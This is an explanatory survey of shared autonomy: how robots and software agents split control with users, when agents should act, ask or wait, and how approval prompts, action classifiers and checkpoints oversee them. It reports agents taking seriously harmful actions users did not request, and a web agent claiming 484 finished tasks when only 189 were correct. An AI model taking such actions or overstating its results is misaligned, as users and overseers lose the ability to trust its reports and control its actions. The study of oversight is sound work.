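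But the search also found a surprising failure in hindsight optimisation. When one bottle stood close behind another and the simulated user wanted the one at the back, the arm stopped at the front bottle and stayed there. The software rated positions close to any object more highly, which helps with the last few centimetres of a grasp. Passing near the front bottle therefore made it look like the goal, and the robot's push towards it cancelled out the user's gentle push towards the back one. A real user could have freed the arm by pushing the joystick all the way. Fontaine and Nikolaidis reproduced scenarios from the search on a real arm, and suggested allowing for users changing their minds, as Jain and Argall had done.

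Another way to avoid the problem is to blend goals instead of movements. *Goal Blending for Responsive Shared Autonomy in a Navigating Vehicle* (Jiang, Warnell and Stone, 2021) applies this to a simulated wheelchair. The software reads the angle of the joystick and places a provisional goal two metres away in that direction. If the goal lands on or near an obstacle, the software shifts it to free space. An ordinary route planner then drives the chair towards it. The user's command always changes the chair's goal, but it never mixes directly with the motor signals.

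Twenty students drove the wheelchair through a doorway, following a line on the floor that the software couldn't detect. In an open room, goal blending and an older system that blended motor commands performed about equally well. With two pedestrians standing near the door, almost everyone using the older system failed on the first attempt, because it judged their sharp turn unsafe and effectively ignored it. They had to reverse 2.29 times on average, compared with 0.12 times with goal blending. So a wheelchair can avoid crashes without ignoring its driver, although the comparison covers only one older system and drivers still had to steer fairly often.

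Goal blending works here because the goal is a point two metres away, which is easy to move a little. The user's larger goals may not be as easy to adjust. For example, blending the goal of reaching a mug with the goal of reaching a glass could send the robot to a spot on the table between them, where there is nothing to pick up.

### How much help people want

A designer could try to avoid these disputes by asking users how much help they want. Gopinath and colleagues did this with 17 people, four of whom had spinal cord injuries. The participants first tried minimum, medium and maximum help. Then, as they used a robot arm to reach for objects, they called out "more", "little less" and so on, and an operator adjusted the three numbers in the blending rule until the participants were satisfied. This adjustment took about ten minutes.

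Everyone found a setting they liked, but often not the fastest one. In seven of the 34 rounds of tuning, people chose a level of help that made them clearly slower than they had been at the highest level they had tried. In 14 rounds, the setting they chose required more switching between the joystick's modes. When they tuned the system again for a second task, people with spinal cord injuries tended to ask for more help and the others for less, even though less help slowed them down.

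With the tuned settings, the two groups' speeds no longer differed by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.096). This is encouraging but weak evidence that the groups performed equally well, because a comparison with only four injured participants could easily miss a real difference.

One reason to turn down useful help is that it weakens the *sense of agency*, a person's feeling that their own actions are causing what happens. Collier, Narayan and Admoni measured this in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), where 24 people used a joystick to guide a robot arm to an object. The experimenters set α to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 without telling the participants which. After each trial, participants rated statements about whether they had controlled the arm and whether it had moved as they intended.

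Participants' sense of agency fell as α rose, while the arm took shorter paths. They seem to have minded that the arm went in a slightly different direction from the one they had asked for. Wrong guesses can't explain the loss, because the software always knew the right object in this study. Unprompted movement can't explain it either, because the arm stayed still unless the participant pushed the joystick. Collier and colleagues propose measuring the angle between the requested and actual directions to estimate when the robot's help is starting to feel like interference. A robot could measure this as it moves.

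The trade-off didn't always hold. In some trials with a high α, the path was almost ideal and the rating was still above neutral, and Collier and colleagues cite other experiments in which automation strengthened people's sense of agency. They also describe a three-week study by Kim and colleagues in which people with spinal cord injuries needed much less effort with full automation but were, on average, more satisfied with manual control.

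Collier and colleagues then gave their participants a dial that set α directly. The dial started at 0.5, and in 54% of 192 trials the average setting was at or near that value. People chose something close to full robot control in 20% of trials and pure manual control in about 5%. In two thirds of trials they didn't touch the dial once the arm was moving. They may have left it alone because using it while steering took too much attention, rather than because they liked an even split. If so, whoever picks the starting value decides how control is divided for most users.

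These methods all assume that the user's goal is fixed and the robot should serve it. But sometimes the robot has information that the user lacks, such as a loose handle on the mug that only the camera can detect. In 2017 work by Nikolaidis and colleagues, described by Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, the robot estimates a user's *adaptability*, meaning how likely the user is to change goals in response to the robot's movements. In the cup example, the arm might pull towards the glass for a moment. If the user goes along with it, the robot continues to the glass. If the user keeps pushing towards the mug, the robot infers that this person won't adapt and helps them reach the mug.

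The approach respects a stubborn user's choice and can lead a flexible user to a better result. It took too much computation to use on an arm that moves continuously, so the robot had to work with a limited set of situations and actions. The user's response is also hard to interpret. A user who stops resisting may have accepted the robot's suggestion, or may have found that resisting isn't worth the trouble. In Aronson and Short's experiment with the misleading robot arm, people learned to work around help that was wrong.

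### Assistance that the robot learns

Blending and hindsight optimisation need a list of goals and a way to plan a route to each. Researchers have tried to avoid both requirements by having the software learn how to help. In 2018, Reddy, Dragan and Levine trained an assistant by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a reward. The assistant picked the action closest to the user's command from those it rated good enough. *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (Schaff and Walter, 2020) describes software that learns a correction to add to the user's command, without knowing in advance the possible goals, how the user behaves, or the physics of the machine.

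By 2026, researchers could start from general robot models that others had already trained. A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and an instruction in words, and produces movements for a robot. It can open a drawer and put a grape in it without anyone programming those steps. It can also make mistakes, which a person can correct with a joystick.

*SAPS* (2026) combines such a model with a user's commands in three ways. In the first, the user takes over completely whenever they touch the controls. The second averages the two commands. In the third, α depends on how closely the commands agree in direction, and the robot contributes most when they agree. *BlenDAgger* (2026), which is about robots that learn from people's corrections, uses a similar rule. The person gets more control when their command differs from the model's, when they push hard, or when the current scene is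 unlike those in the model's training data.

These rules address the worst result from 2012. Under Dragan and Srinivasa's aggressive rule, the robot took control because the arm was near an object, however much the user disagreed. If disagreement lowers α, a user can correct a wrong guess by steering the other way. But the robot then helps least when the user is the one making the mistake. A tremor that sends the joystick the wrong way, for example, would look just like a correction.

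Averaging still causes trouble with the new models. Several movements may be sensible at a given moment, such as reaching for the drawer or for the grape, and the model produces one of them partly at random. *Assistron* (2026) compared plain averaging, unaided control and a new method on the task with the grape and the drawer. Averaging could become ineffective when the model's movement conflicted with the user's command. The new method gave steadier help by accounting for the whole range of movements the model might produce and favouring those that fit the command. Trautman had recommended a similar approach 11 years earlier.

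Many models that generate robot movements, including diffusion models and the related type in *Assistron*, start with random numbers and refine them in steps until they form a plausible action. One way to include the user's input is to start from the user's command with some random noise added, and let the model refine that instead. Adding more noise gives the model more influence over the result. But the model in *Assistron* generates 32 numbers at a time, of which the robot uses only eight, and a joystick command supplies no starting values for the other 24. *Assistron* therefore starts from random numbers as usual and uses the command to guide each refinement step.

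The user's and the model's commands can't be blended for the gripper. If the user signals it to open and the model signals it to close, a half-open gripper will drop the grape or fail to pick it up. *SAPS* therefore gives the user priority. After the user opens or closes the gripper, the model can't reverse the choice for five seconds on the real robot, and in simulation it must try twice before the gripper responds. Most of a software agent's actions are more like the gripper's than the arm's, since no value of α produces an action between archiving a draft and deleting it.

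## Deciding when an agent should act, ask or wait

A software agent can't use policy blending to decide whether to delete a file, because there is no average of deleting it and keeping it. Arbitration in software therefore means choosing who decides each step. The agent can decide for itself, ask the user, or postpone the decision.

### What a question is worth

Suppose the agent tidying the Alder folder has understood what the user wants done with the old drafts with probability p. Asking costs the user c, and a wrong action costs L. If the agent acts, the expected cost is (1 − p) × L. If it asks, and the answer settles the matter, the cost is c. Acting is therefore cheaper when:

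p > 1 − c/L

Suppose answering a question and getting back to other work takes the user one minute. If the agent archives drafts that should have stayed where they were, undoing it takes five minutes, so the agent should archive without asking only if it is more than 80% sure the user wants that. If it permanently deletes drafts the user needed, rewriting them might take 500 minutes, and the threshold rises to 99.8%. An agent that is 95% sure what the user wants should therefore archive without asking, but ask before permanently deleting.

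The approach goes back to 1999, when Eric Horvitz proposed using expected utility to decide when software should offer a service nobody had requested. His program LookOut identified scheduling tasks in a user's email, where a wrong guess was mostly a nuisance. An agent with a delete command can do more damage, and the rule becomes harder to apply as L grows. At a threshold of 99.8%, the agent would have to distinguish a 99.7% chance from a 99.9% chance, which probably no current model can do for a vague instruction. A designer might reasonably have the agent ask before every permanent deletion unless the user explicitly requested it.

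Designers can also lower L. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate a computer's screen and keyboard, recommends that agents use drafts, dry runs and recycling bins wherever the task allows. If deleted files go to a bin and take ten minutes to restore, the threshold drops from 99.8% to 90%. The agent then needs to ask far fewer questions, even if it understands the user no better.

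Waiting is sometimes better than either acting or asking. The agent could announce that it will archive the drafts in ten minutes unless the user objects, which is the sixth level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Suppose the notice takes up six seconds of the user's attention, and the user sees it in time to stop a mistake half the time. For an agent that is 90% sure of its reading, the expected costs in minutes are:

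| | Act at once | Announce, then act | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive the drafts | 0.5 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Delete them permanently | 50 | 25.1 | 1 |

Announcing an action before taking it works best for archiving, where a missed notice does little harm. It is a poor choice for permanent deletion, since the user may be in a meeting and not see the notice in time.

### Prompts that users approve without reading

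So far the calculation assumes that users read what they approve. Let d be the probability that an approval prompt catches a mistake. The expected cost of asking is then c + (1 − p)(1 − d)L, and acting is cheaper when:

p > 1 − c/(dL)

If users catch one mistake in five, the threshold for permanent deletion falls from 99.8% to 99%. For archiving it falls to zero, because on average a one-minute prompt with a one-in-five chance of saving five minutes saves no more time than it takes.

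Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about the company's coding agent, includes a direct estimate of d. Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

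If a prompt catches only 5% of mistakes, the formula lowers the threshold for permanent deletion to 96%, so an agent that was 97% sure would delete the drafts without asking. The expected loss from doing so is 15 minutes, and the prompt would take a minute to save only 45 seconds of that. Now suppose a better prompt takes three minutes to read and catches 90% of mistakes. The expected loss is then 4.5 minutes, including the reading time and the mistakes that still get through. Making prompts easier to understand can save far more time than removing them.

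The formula also leaves out how one prompt affects the next. A user who clicks "allow" on 50 prompts without reading them may do the same on the 51st out of habit, and that could be the one that matters. Because each click may take only three seconds, the formula can make each prompt seem worth showing even if it rarely catches anything. People also tire during a long session, so the number of prompts may not fully explain the fall from 17% to 5%.

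The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, which may have made them less careful than usual. However, they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was defending a change to its product.

Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with this but harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. They may be approving carelessly, or they may be checking each command and finding 97% of them fine. Planting a known mistake, as Anthropic did with its testers, distinguishes between the two explanations.

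Many users remove the prompts altogether. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which amounts to allowing nearly any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. The value of d is zero for anything a standing permission covers.

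People who approve fewer of an agent's actions in advance may still be supervising it. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but someone who approves nothing in advance also has more mistakes to interrupt, and the figures don't measure how many went unnoticed. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing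 too much.

The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that how closely they watched an agent depended on the risk, the complexity of the task, their trust in the agent and the time they had. One felt that following an agent too closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI". People who decide this way will approve routine commands quickly, which makes sense, but they may also approve a dangerous command that looks routine.

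### Letting software sort the actions

If people rarely catch dangerous commands, a developer can have another program check them. Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic began making the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026, sends each action through a classifier. The classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment, and to let the rest proceed. After a block, the agent usually tries to find a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

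Some of the checks amount to estimating L. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier checks whether there is any. Before the agent uploads code, the classifier checks whether the destination is public or private, because an upload that is routine to a private destination can be a leak if the destination is public. There are a few actions the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside service, however the agent justifies them.

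Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers saw. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, and the testers stopped only six that it let through. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that this is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run. The commands were also meant to look dangerous. Deleting 14 old drafts from a folder that the user asked the agent to tidy doesn't look dangerous, so auto mode might do much worse at catching that kind of misunderstanding.

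Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

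Other companies sort actions in similar ways. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends three tiers based on impact and reversibility: the agent acts alone, acts and notifies someone, or waits for approval. Microsoft lets customers name a person for a computer-using agent to contact when it needs confirmation or more information. That person may know little about the task, which could both raise c and lower d.

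Tiers are easier to apply than a probability threshold because a designer can set them without knowing p, but they treat every action in a tier alike. An agent told to "permanently delete the old drafts" would have to ask for approval before deleting them, just like one told to "tidy the folder", and the first user would learn to treat approval prompts as a formality.

Irreversible actions are rare enough that a product could ask users about them carefully. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls from agents built on its models took irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. The percentage is approximate because a language model classified each call from limited context. About half the calls came from software engineering, where actions are unusually easy to undo.

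### When one mistake leads to another

There is also a strong argument for asking more. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Should Users Check?* that Horvitz's method weighs one decision at a time. But an agent's early decisions affect everything it does afterwards. If each step has a 90% chance of being right, the chance of getting ten in a row right is only about 35%. Newer agents make fewer mistakes per step but take more steps. At 99.5% per step, the chance of completing 200 steps without a mistake is about 37%. These figures assume that agents never correct their own mistakes, but sometimes they do.

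If the agent misreads how the user wants the Alder folder organised and builds an hour's work on that reading, L is 60 minutes instead of five, and the threshold for acting without asking rises from 80% to about 98%.

Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people check the work of commercial agents. When the final result looked wrong, people typically searched from the beginning for the first bad step, told the agent how to fix it, and waited for the agent to redo the rest. Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the end to check.

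From this pattern the researchers built a model that chooses when to pause for a check. The expected time to finish from the last verified step, if the next check comes at step j, is the sum of:

- the time the user needs to check step j;
- the chance that all steps since the last check are right, times the expected time to finish from j;
- for each step where the first mistake might be, the chance that it is there, times the time to find it, correct it, redo the affected steps and finish the task.

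The model works backwards from the end of the task, finding the best next check for every starting point. In one example with five steps, the chances of success are 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and checking, inspecting or redoing a step takes one unit of time. Once the user has verified the first step, the best plan is to check after the second and third, then let the last two run without a check between them.

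Forty-eight people then tried this schedule on simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Checks along the way cut the average task time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds with a single check at the end to 229. They saved about 29% when the agent's mistake came early, made almost no difference when it came in the middle, and added 4.5% when it came late. Each check was also quicker because the user had fewer steps to consider, and 81% of participants preferred the extra checks.

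The experiment probably overstates the benefit for current agents. Six of each person's seven trials contained a mistake, and the simulated agents had about a one-in-three chance of completing a task correctly. With a more reliable agent, users would find nothing wrong in more of their checks. The model also assumes that a user who checks will recognise a wrong result. Even in the first study, where people were looking for mistakes, they missed a mistake in five of 40 trials.

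The arguments for fewer and for more interruptions both depend on the product dL. Unread prompts lower d, which favours acting, while compounding mistakes raise L, which favours asking. In the example of the misorganised folder, where L is 60 minutes, if users read the prompt 5% of the time, asking is worthwhile only when the agent is less than 67% sure. If a clear summary raised d to 80%, asking would be worthwhile until the agent was about 98% sure. This suggests using a few checks that show the user something substantial, mostly early in the task, and few or no prompts for routine steps.

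### Asking about the plan

An agent can check for disagreement early by showing the user a plan before it starts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, and takes this as a sign that people look at plans more carefully. But a plan also contains more to disagree with. If a plan combined 16 independent decisions and users had a 3% chance of objecting to each, they would reject 39% of plans without reading any more closely. Users may also reject a plan simply because it is a convenient way to ask for a change.

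Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of planning more directly in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*. They compared four ways of supervising an agent, with 48 participants working on live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided decisions between the person and the agent and how closely they involved the person while the agent worked.

Agents took problematic actions less often with the plan-based strategies, but planning didn't improve people's chances of correcting such actions to the same degree once they were visible. Across the experiment, the choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions people faced more reliably than it affected whether they could correct them. No strategy scored best on every subjective measure. The clearest differences were in trust, and they depended on the context.

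In the formula, planning seems to raise p more than it raises d. It clears up misunderstandings before the agent starts, but doesn't necessarily help a user notice when the agent departs from the plan. The participants' comments fit this reading. Whether they stepped in depended partly on recognising that a risky moment needed their judgement, and having a stop button within reach didn't ensure that they would. For the Alder folder, the user might approve a plan that includes "remove outdated drafts", and the agent might still delete something the user never meant it to.

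### Learning when users step in

Another approach is to learn from users' behaviour. For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people as they each did 20 tasks with a web-browsing agent. The researchers set half the tasks, and the other half were the participants' own. On the set tasks, the agent took an average of 7.1 steps and the person took 1.6. On the participants' own tasks, the agent took 6.1 and the person took 0.9.

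People often stepped in because the agent had clicked the wrong thing or was stuck in a loop. Others realised while watching it that they had left something out, such as the brand of toothpaste they wanted. People also took over when a web page was too complicated for the agent, or to prevent a mistake they had seen before.

The researchers sorted the participants into four groups. Hands-off users almost never stepped in. Takeover users stepped in rarely and late, and then usually finished the task themselves. Hands-on users stepped in often and kept exchanging control with the agent. Collaborative users made short, earlier corrections and consistently gave control back. The sorting method had to produce four groups, and 20 people are too few to show that these are natural types. Still, the differences are large enough that a single setting for how often the agent asks would suit some participants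 badly.

Huq and colleagues then trained language models to predict, before each of the agent's steps, whether the user would intervene. The test covered 251 steps, and users had intervened at about one in seven of them. The F1 score in the table combines the share of interventions a model predicted with the share of its predictions that were right. The timing score is higher for predictions at the exact step and lower for earlier false alarms. Both scores range from 0 to 1.

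| Method | Steps predicted correctly | F1 score for interventions | Timing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 85.3% | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Always ask | 14.7% | 0.257 | 0.151 |
| GPT-4o | 74.1% | 0.198 | 0.147 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 68.1% | 0.231 | 0.293 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.1% | 0.286 | 0.262 |
| Gemma 27B, before training | 23.9% | 0.264 | 0.187 |
| Gemma 27B, after training | 85.3% | 0.302 | 0.303 |

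Training raised Gemma's accuracy by 61 percentage points, but only to the level of an agent that never asks. On F1 score, a more informative measure, the trained model was only slightly better than an agent that asks at every step. Newer models might do better, but the task is hard because two users looking at the same screen may disagree about whether to step in.

Sixteen people then used an agent that paused when the trained model predicted an intervention. Their ratings were 36.8% higher on average than those the original 20 participants had given the older agent. Only four people had used both, and Huq and colleagues didn't assign people to the two versions at random, so differences between the groups could explain part of the gain.

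The model learns when users step in, which isn't always when they should. If a user misses a mistake, the recording shows no intervention at that step, and the model learns to carry on in similar cases.

### Pausing at choices the user cannot see

This problem is especially serious for blind users, who can't glance at the screen to see what an agent is passing over. In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) had four blind and low-vision people use a web agent for a week. The agent reported finishing 484 tasks but had done only 189 of them correctly. In 182 of the others, the user hadn't stated a preference that mattered, or several options fitted the request equally well. Interviews about a sample of the ambiguous tasks showed that in 95% of cases, participants hadn't realised there was more than one valid option.

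In one case, a user asked for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water, and the agent picked one of several equally priced products without mentioning the other flavours. Under the act-or-ask rule, this might be a small loss. But a user who never hears about the alternatives can't report the loss, so a designer who relies on complaints will set L too low.

Peng and colleagues built Morae, an agent that looks for such choices before each step. A language model writes questions about possible ambiguities, such as whether several products fit the request, and answers them from the user's words, the current page and the steps so far. If it finds an ambiguity, it also checks whether it has gathered enough detail for the user to choose well. If not, it keeps working and asks later. For the sparkling water, Morae would sort the products by price before pausing, then present the cheapest ones with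 their flavours and ratings.

The researchers tested this on 256 tasks, half of which needed a pause. An agent succeeded if it paused at exactly the right step, or completed the task without pausing when no pause was needed. Precision is the share of an agent's pauses that were correct, and recall is the share of necessary pauses it made.

| Method | Success when a pause was needed | Success when no pause was needed | Precision | Recall |
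|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to pause when unsure | 18.0% | 33.1% | 60.0% | 18.6% |
| Looks for ambiguity at every step | 41.1% | 27.9% | 32.6% | 57.9% |
| OpenAI Operator | 50.8% | 55.5% | 58.7% | 59.1% |
| Morae | 65.6% | 44.8% | 59.7% | 69.8% |

The methods in the second and fourth rows both looked for ambiguity at every step, but Morae also waited if it judged that it was too early to ask, which nearly doubled its precision. Still, four in ten of its pauses were wrong, and it did worse than Operator, OpenAI's web agent at the time, on tasks that needed no pause. The test tasks also came from the same four people's requests as the examples Peng and colleagues used to design Morae.

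In another study, ten blind and low-vision people tried three agents on shopping, calendar and document tasks. With Morae, they completed an average of 5.5 of nine tasks, compared with 3.9 with Operator and 2.6 with the agent from the first study. They also made more choices that matched their preferences. Morae was slower, averaging 129 seconds, compared with 87 for Operator and 56 for the first study's agent. All ten preferred Morae, although one was comfortable with fewer pauses and suggested letting users set how often it pauses.

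### Help that leaves options open

The methods so far depend on the agent estimating what the user wants, or at least noticing that it doesn't know. Some researchers have tried to avoid this by rewarding help that gives the user more control over what happens next, whatever the goal. They measure that control with a quantity called *empowerment*:

empowerment = the largest possible value of I(user's actions; resulting state)

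Here I is mutual information, which measures how much a person's actions determine the outcome. If every action has a predictable result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the person can bring about within a set number of steps. A user who can keep or delete each of 14 drafts has 2¹⁴ possible outcomes, or 14 bits of empowerment over the drafts. If the agent permanently deletes them all, only one outcome is left and empowerment falls to zero. The agent can tell that deletion removes options without knowing which drafts the user wants.

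*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compared this approach with goal inference in a simulation. A simulated person tried to reach a goal on a grid, but heavy blocks that only a robot could move were in the way. When four blocks surrounded the person, goal inference succeeded in every trial if the robot had two candidate goals and one was correct. The success rate was 55% if the correct goal was missing from the list, and 50% if the list included every square on the grid. The robot sometimes pushed a block onto the real goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the robot no new evidence to correct its mistake.

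When the robot used empowerment, the person succeeded in every trial but needed 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.57 when the robot inferred the goal from a short, correct list. So a robot with a good list of goals should probably infer the goal from it. A software agent seldom has such a list, which makes empowerment more attractive, even though it is slower.

Du and colleagues then tested shared autonomy with real people, who had to land a simulated spacecraft that is hard to control. Calculating empowerment exactly would have been too slow, so the software used a rough substitute based on how much the craft's possible later positions varied. The assistant learned to steady the craft, and people landed successfully more often.

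*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to coding assistants, which suggest the next lines as a programmer types. A long suggestion can start well but later contain a wrong assumption that the programmer has to find and remove. The researchers wanted the assistant to write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

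One coding assistant was trained on programs that people had written, each cut at a random point. A language model estimated the probability of the text that followed, and the assistant learned to produce the longest continuation whose overall probability stayed above a threshold. Suppose the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 98%, 97%, 95% and 40%, and the threshold is 50%. The first three together have a probability of about 90%, but adding the fourth lowers it to about 36%, so the assistant learns to stop after three. This method doesn't require user ratings or a guess about what the program is for.

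In a study of 18 programmers, 78% preferred an assistant trained for empowerment to another assistant. It made 38% fewer suggestions, programmers accepted them 31% more often, and they later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. In a separate test, a language model played the programmer. Its success rate on difficult problems was nearly three times as high with the empowerment-trained assistant as with one trained in the ordinary way on the same kind of data.

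Stopping causes little delay for an assistant of this kind because the programmer is already at the keyboard, but an agent that stops halfway through a folder may wait hours for a reply. Empowerment also can't be an agent's only aim, since some users want fewer options. Someone who asks for the permanent deletion of old medical records, for example, doesn't want the agent to keep them available. Du and colleagues allow for other aims by adding empowerment to an ordinary reward, with a weight that the designer has to choose.

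The coding method has a further weakness outside coding. It uses predictability as a sign that the user has no real decision to make, regardless of how much harm a mistake would do. If a user asks an agent to tidy a folder and the outdated drafts have been listed, the most predictable next command might well be the one that deletes them.

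## Making the goal clear from the first movements

When a machine acts without asking, its user can still prevent a mistake by noticing it early enough to step in. With a robot arm, the user can only notice once the arm's movement shows which object it is reaching for. Roboticists have developed ways to plan movements that show this early, usually by making the arm swing wide of the other objects. In simple scenes, these movements help people coordinate with a robot, but the benefit depends on the layout of the objects, the type of robot and how much the movement is exaggerated.

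### Goal inference with the roles reversed

In shared autonomy, a robot infers its user's goal from joystick inputs. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, modelled the opposite case, in which a person infers the robot's goal from its motion. They assumed that people expect robots to be efficient, so a less efficient path is less expected. Efficiency might be measured simply by the path's length.

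Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, set out the method in full. An observer who knows the goal expects the cheapest path to it, so the predictability score is:

predictability = exp(−cost of the whole path)

An observer who doesn't know the goal can compare how efficient the path so far would be for each object. If all the goals start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

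P(goal | path so far) ∝ exp(−wasted cost for that goal)

The wasted cost is the cost so far, plus the cheapest way to reach the goal from here, minus what the cheapest path from the start would have cost. The legibility score is then the average probability of the true goal over the whole movement, with more weight on the early part:

legibility = sum of (T − t) × P(true goal | path up to t) / sum of (T − t)

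Here t is the time since the movement began and T is its total duration.

Suppose a robot's hand starts at (0, 0), with a glass at (1, 10) and a mug at (−1, 10). Each unit is 10 cm, so both objects are a metre ahead and 20 cm apart. The robot is reaching for the glass, and its cost function is the length of the path.

If the hand moves in a straight line to the glass, it is at (0.5, 5) halfway along. Its path so far has added no distance to the trip if it is going to the glass, and only 0.20 units if it is going to the mug. Since exp(0) is 1 and exp(−0.20) is 0.82, the probability of the glass is 1/(1 + 0.82), or 55%, so an observer's guess halfway through the movement is only slightly better than chance.

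Now suppose the hand goes through (2, 5), further to the right. By then it has wasted 0.43 units if it is going to the glass and 1.17 if it is going to the mug. The exponentials are 0.65 and 0.31, so the probability of the glass is 68%. The path is only 4% longer than the straight one, but its predictability score is 35% lower.

| Probability that the goal is the glass | Straight path | Path through (2, 5) |
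|---|---|---|
| About a quarter of the way | 52% | 57% |
| Halfway | 55% | 68% |
| About three quarters of the way | 63% | 73% |
| Average, weighted 3 to 2 to 1 | 55% | 63% |

The last row is a rough legibility score, because the weights T − t at those three moments are in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1.

These percentages also depend on how strongly the observer expects the robot to move efficiently. If every unit of wasted distance counted double, the halfway figures would be 60% and 81%. *A new approach to evaluating legibility* (2022) compares several other ways researchers score legibility.

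To plan a legible movement, the software starts with the most predictable path and changes it in small steps that raise the legibility score. These changes produce the sideways swing, an exaggeration animators have long used to make a character's actions clear, without anyone programming the robot to exaggerate.

The software exaggerates the motion more when the objects are closer together. But if three objects stand in a row, it sends the hand straight to the middle one, because a swing to either side would suggest one of the others. It may also take the hand closer to an obstacle than people would expect, if that helps distinguish the two goals.

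### When people watched the movements

Dragan and Srinivasa tested these scores on 432 people recruited online. Each person watched a video in which a dot, a human or HERB (the robot from the pair's 2012 experiment) reached for one of two objects close together. The videos of the human left out the head so that viewers couldn't follow the person's gaze.

Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal, and were scored on both speed and accuracy. Random guessing would have earned about 2.5. People who saw the legible path averaged 6.75, against 5.73 for those who saw the predictable one (p = 0.019), but the choice of path accounted for only about 2% of the variation in scores. The legible path also seemed to help less with the human arm, where viewers who saw it answered accurately but slowly.

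Other participants knew the goal, drew the path they expected, and then rated how well the video matched their drawing. The predictable path matched better for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. Some people drew a straight line for HERB, and others drew something closer to the legible path.

Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people what they expected of HERB and got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would have to come in from the side to avoid knocking over the other object. Another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would push against the other object for support. The formula depends on what the observer considers efficient, and these five people disagreed about what that was for an unfamiliar robot. This probably helps explain why the effects were so small.

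### How much exaggeration is too much

The legibility score has a flaw when nothing limits how much the software can exaggerate the motion. In the example with the glass and the mug, sending the hand through (5, 5) would raise the halfway probability to 80% and make the path 34% longer than the straight one. Sending it through (10, 5), a metre to the right, would raise the probability to 86% but make the path more than twice as long as the straight one. With the cost function used in the experiments, which was based on the square of the hand's speed, the software could always improve the score by swinging the hand wider.

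A person who saw a robot's hand go a metre out of its way would probably think it was broken or heading for something else. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore limit how inefficient the path can be. The software looks for the most legible path within that limit.

To find out where the cap should be, Dragan and Srinivasa showed people a dot moving under one of seven caps. The lowest allowed only the most predictable path, and the other six doubled from 10 to 320. In the 297 usable responses, legibility rose up to a cap of 40 and then levelled off. They had expected it to fall at the highest caps but found no statistically significant drop.

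This may be because, at the highest cap, people tended either to decide almost immediately or to wait until the dot had nearly arrived. The score therefore reflected little of how they interpreted the middle of the movement. In a follow-up, 90 people watched the first half of a path and then had to answer. They were more confident with a cap of 40 than with a cap of 320 or with the predictable path. With a cap of 320, they were also significantly more likely to believe that the dot was going to neither object.

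The legibility formula has the same weakness as goal inference with a fixed list of goals. It models an observer who considers only the goals on the list, but a person can always conclude that the robot is doing something else.

The right cap depends on the situation. Dragan and Srinivasa got the value of 40 from one layout, one cost function and a dot on a screen, and they left open how a robot should choose a cap elsewhere. They suggested a tighter cap for human arms, because even slightly odd human movements seemed to make viewers less sure.

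### Making tea with a robot

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people prepare tea orders with a robot rather than watch one on video. The robot fetched a coloured cup while the participant collected ingredients from bins of the same colour, so participants could not start until they knew which cup it was reaching for.

Each participant worked with functional, predictable and legible motion. Functional motion came from an ordinary planner that only had to reach the cup without hitting anything. All three took the robot the same amount of time, and the main comparison used an order where the possible cups were close together.

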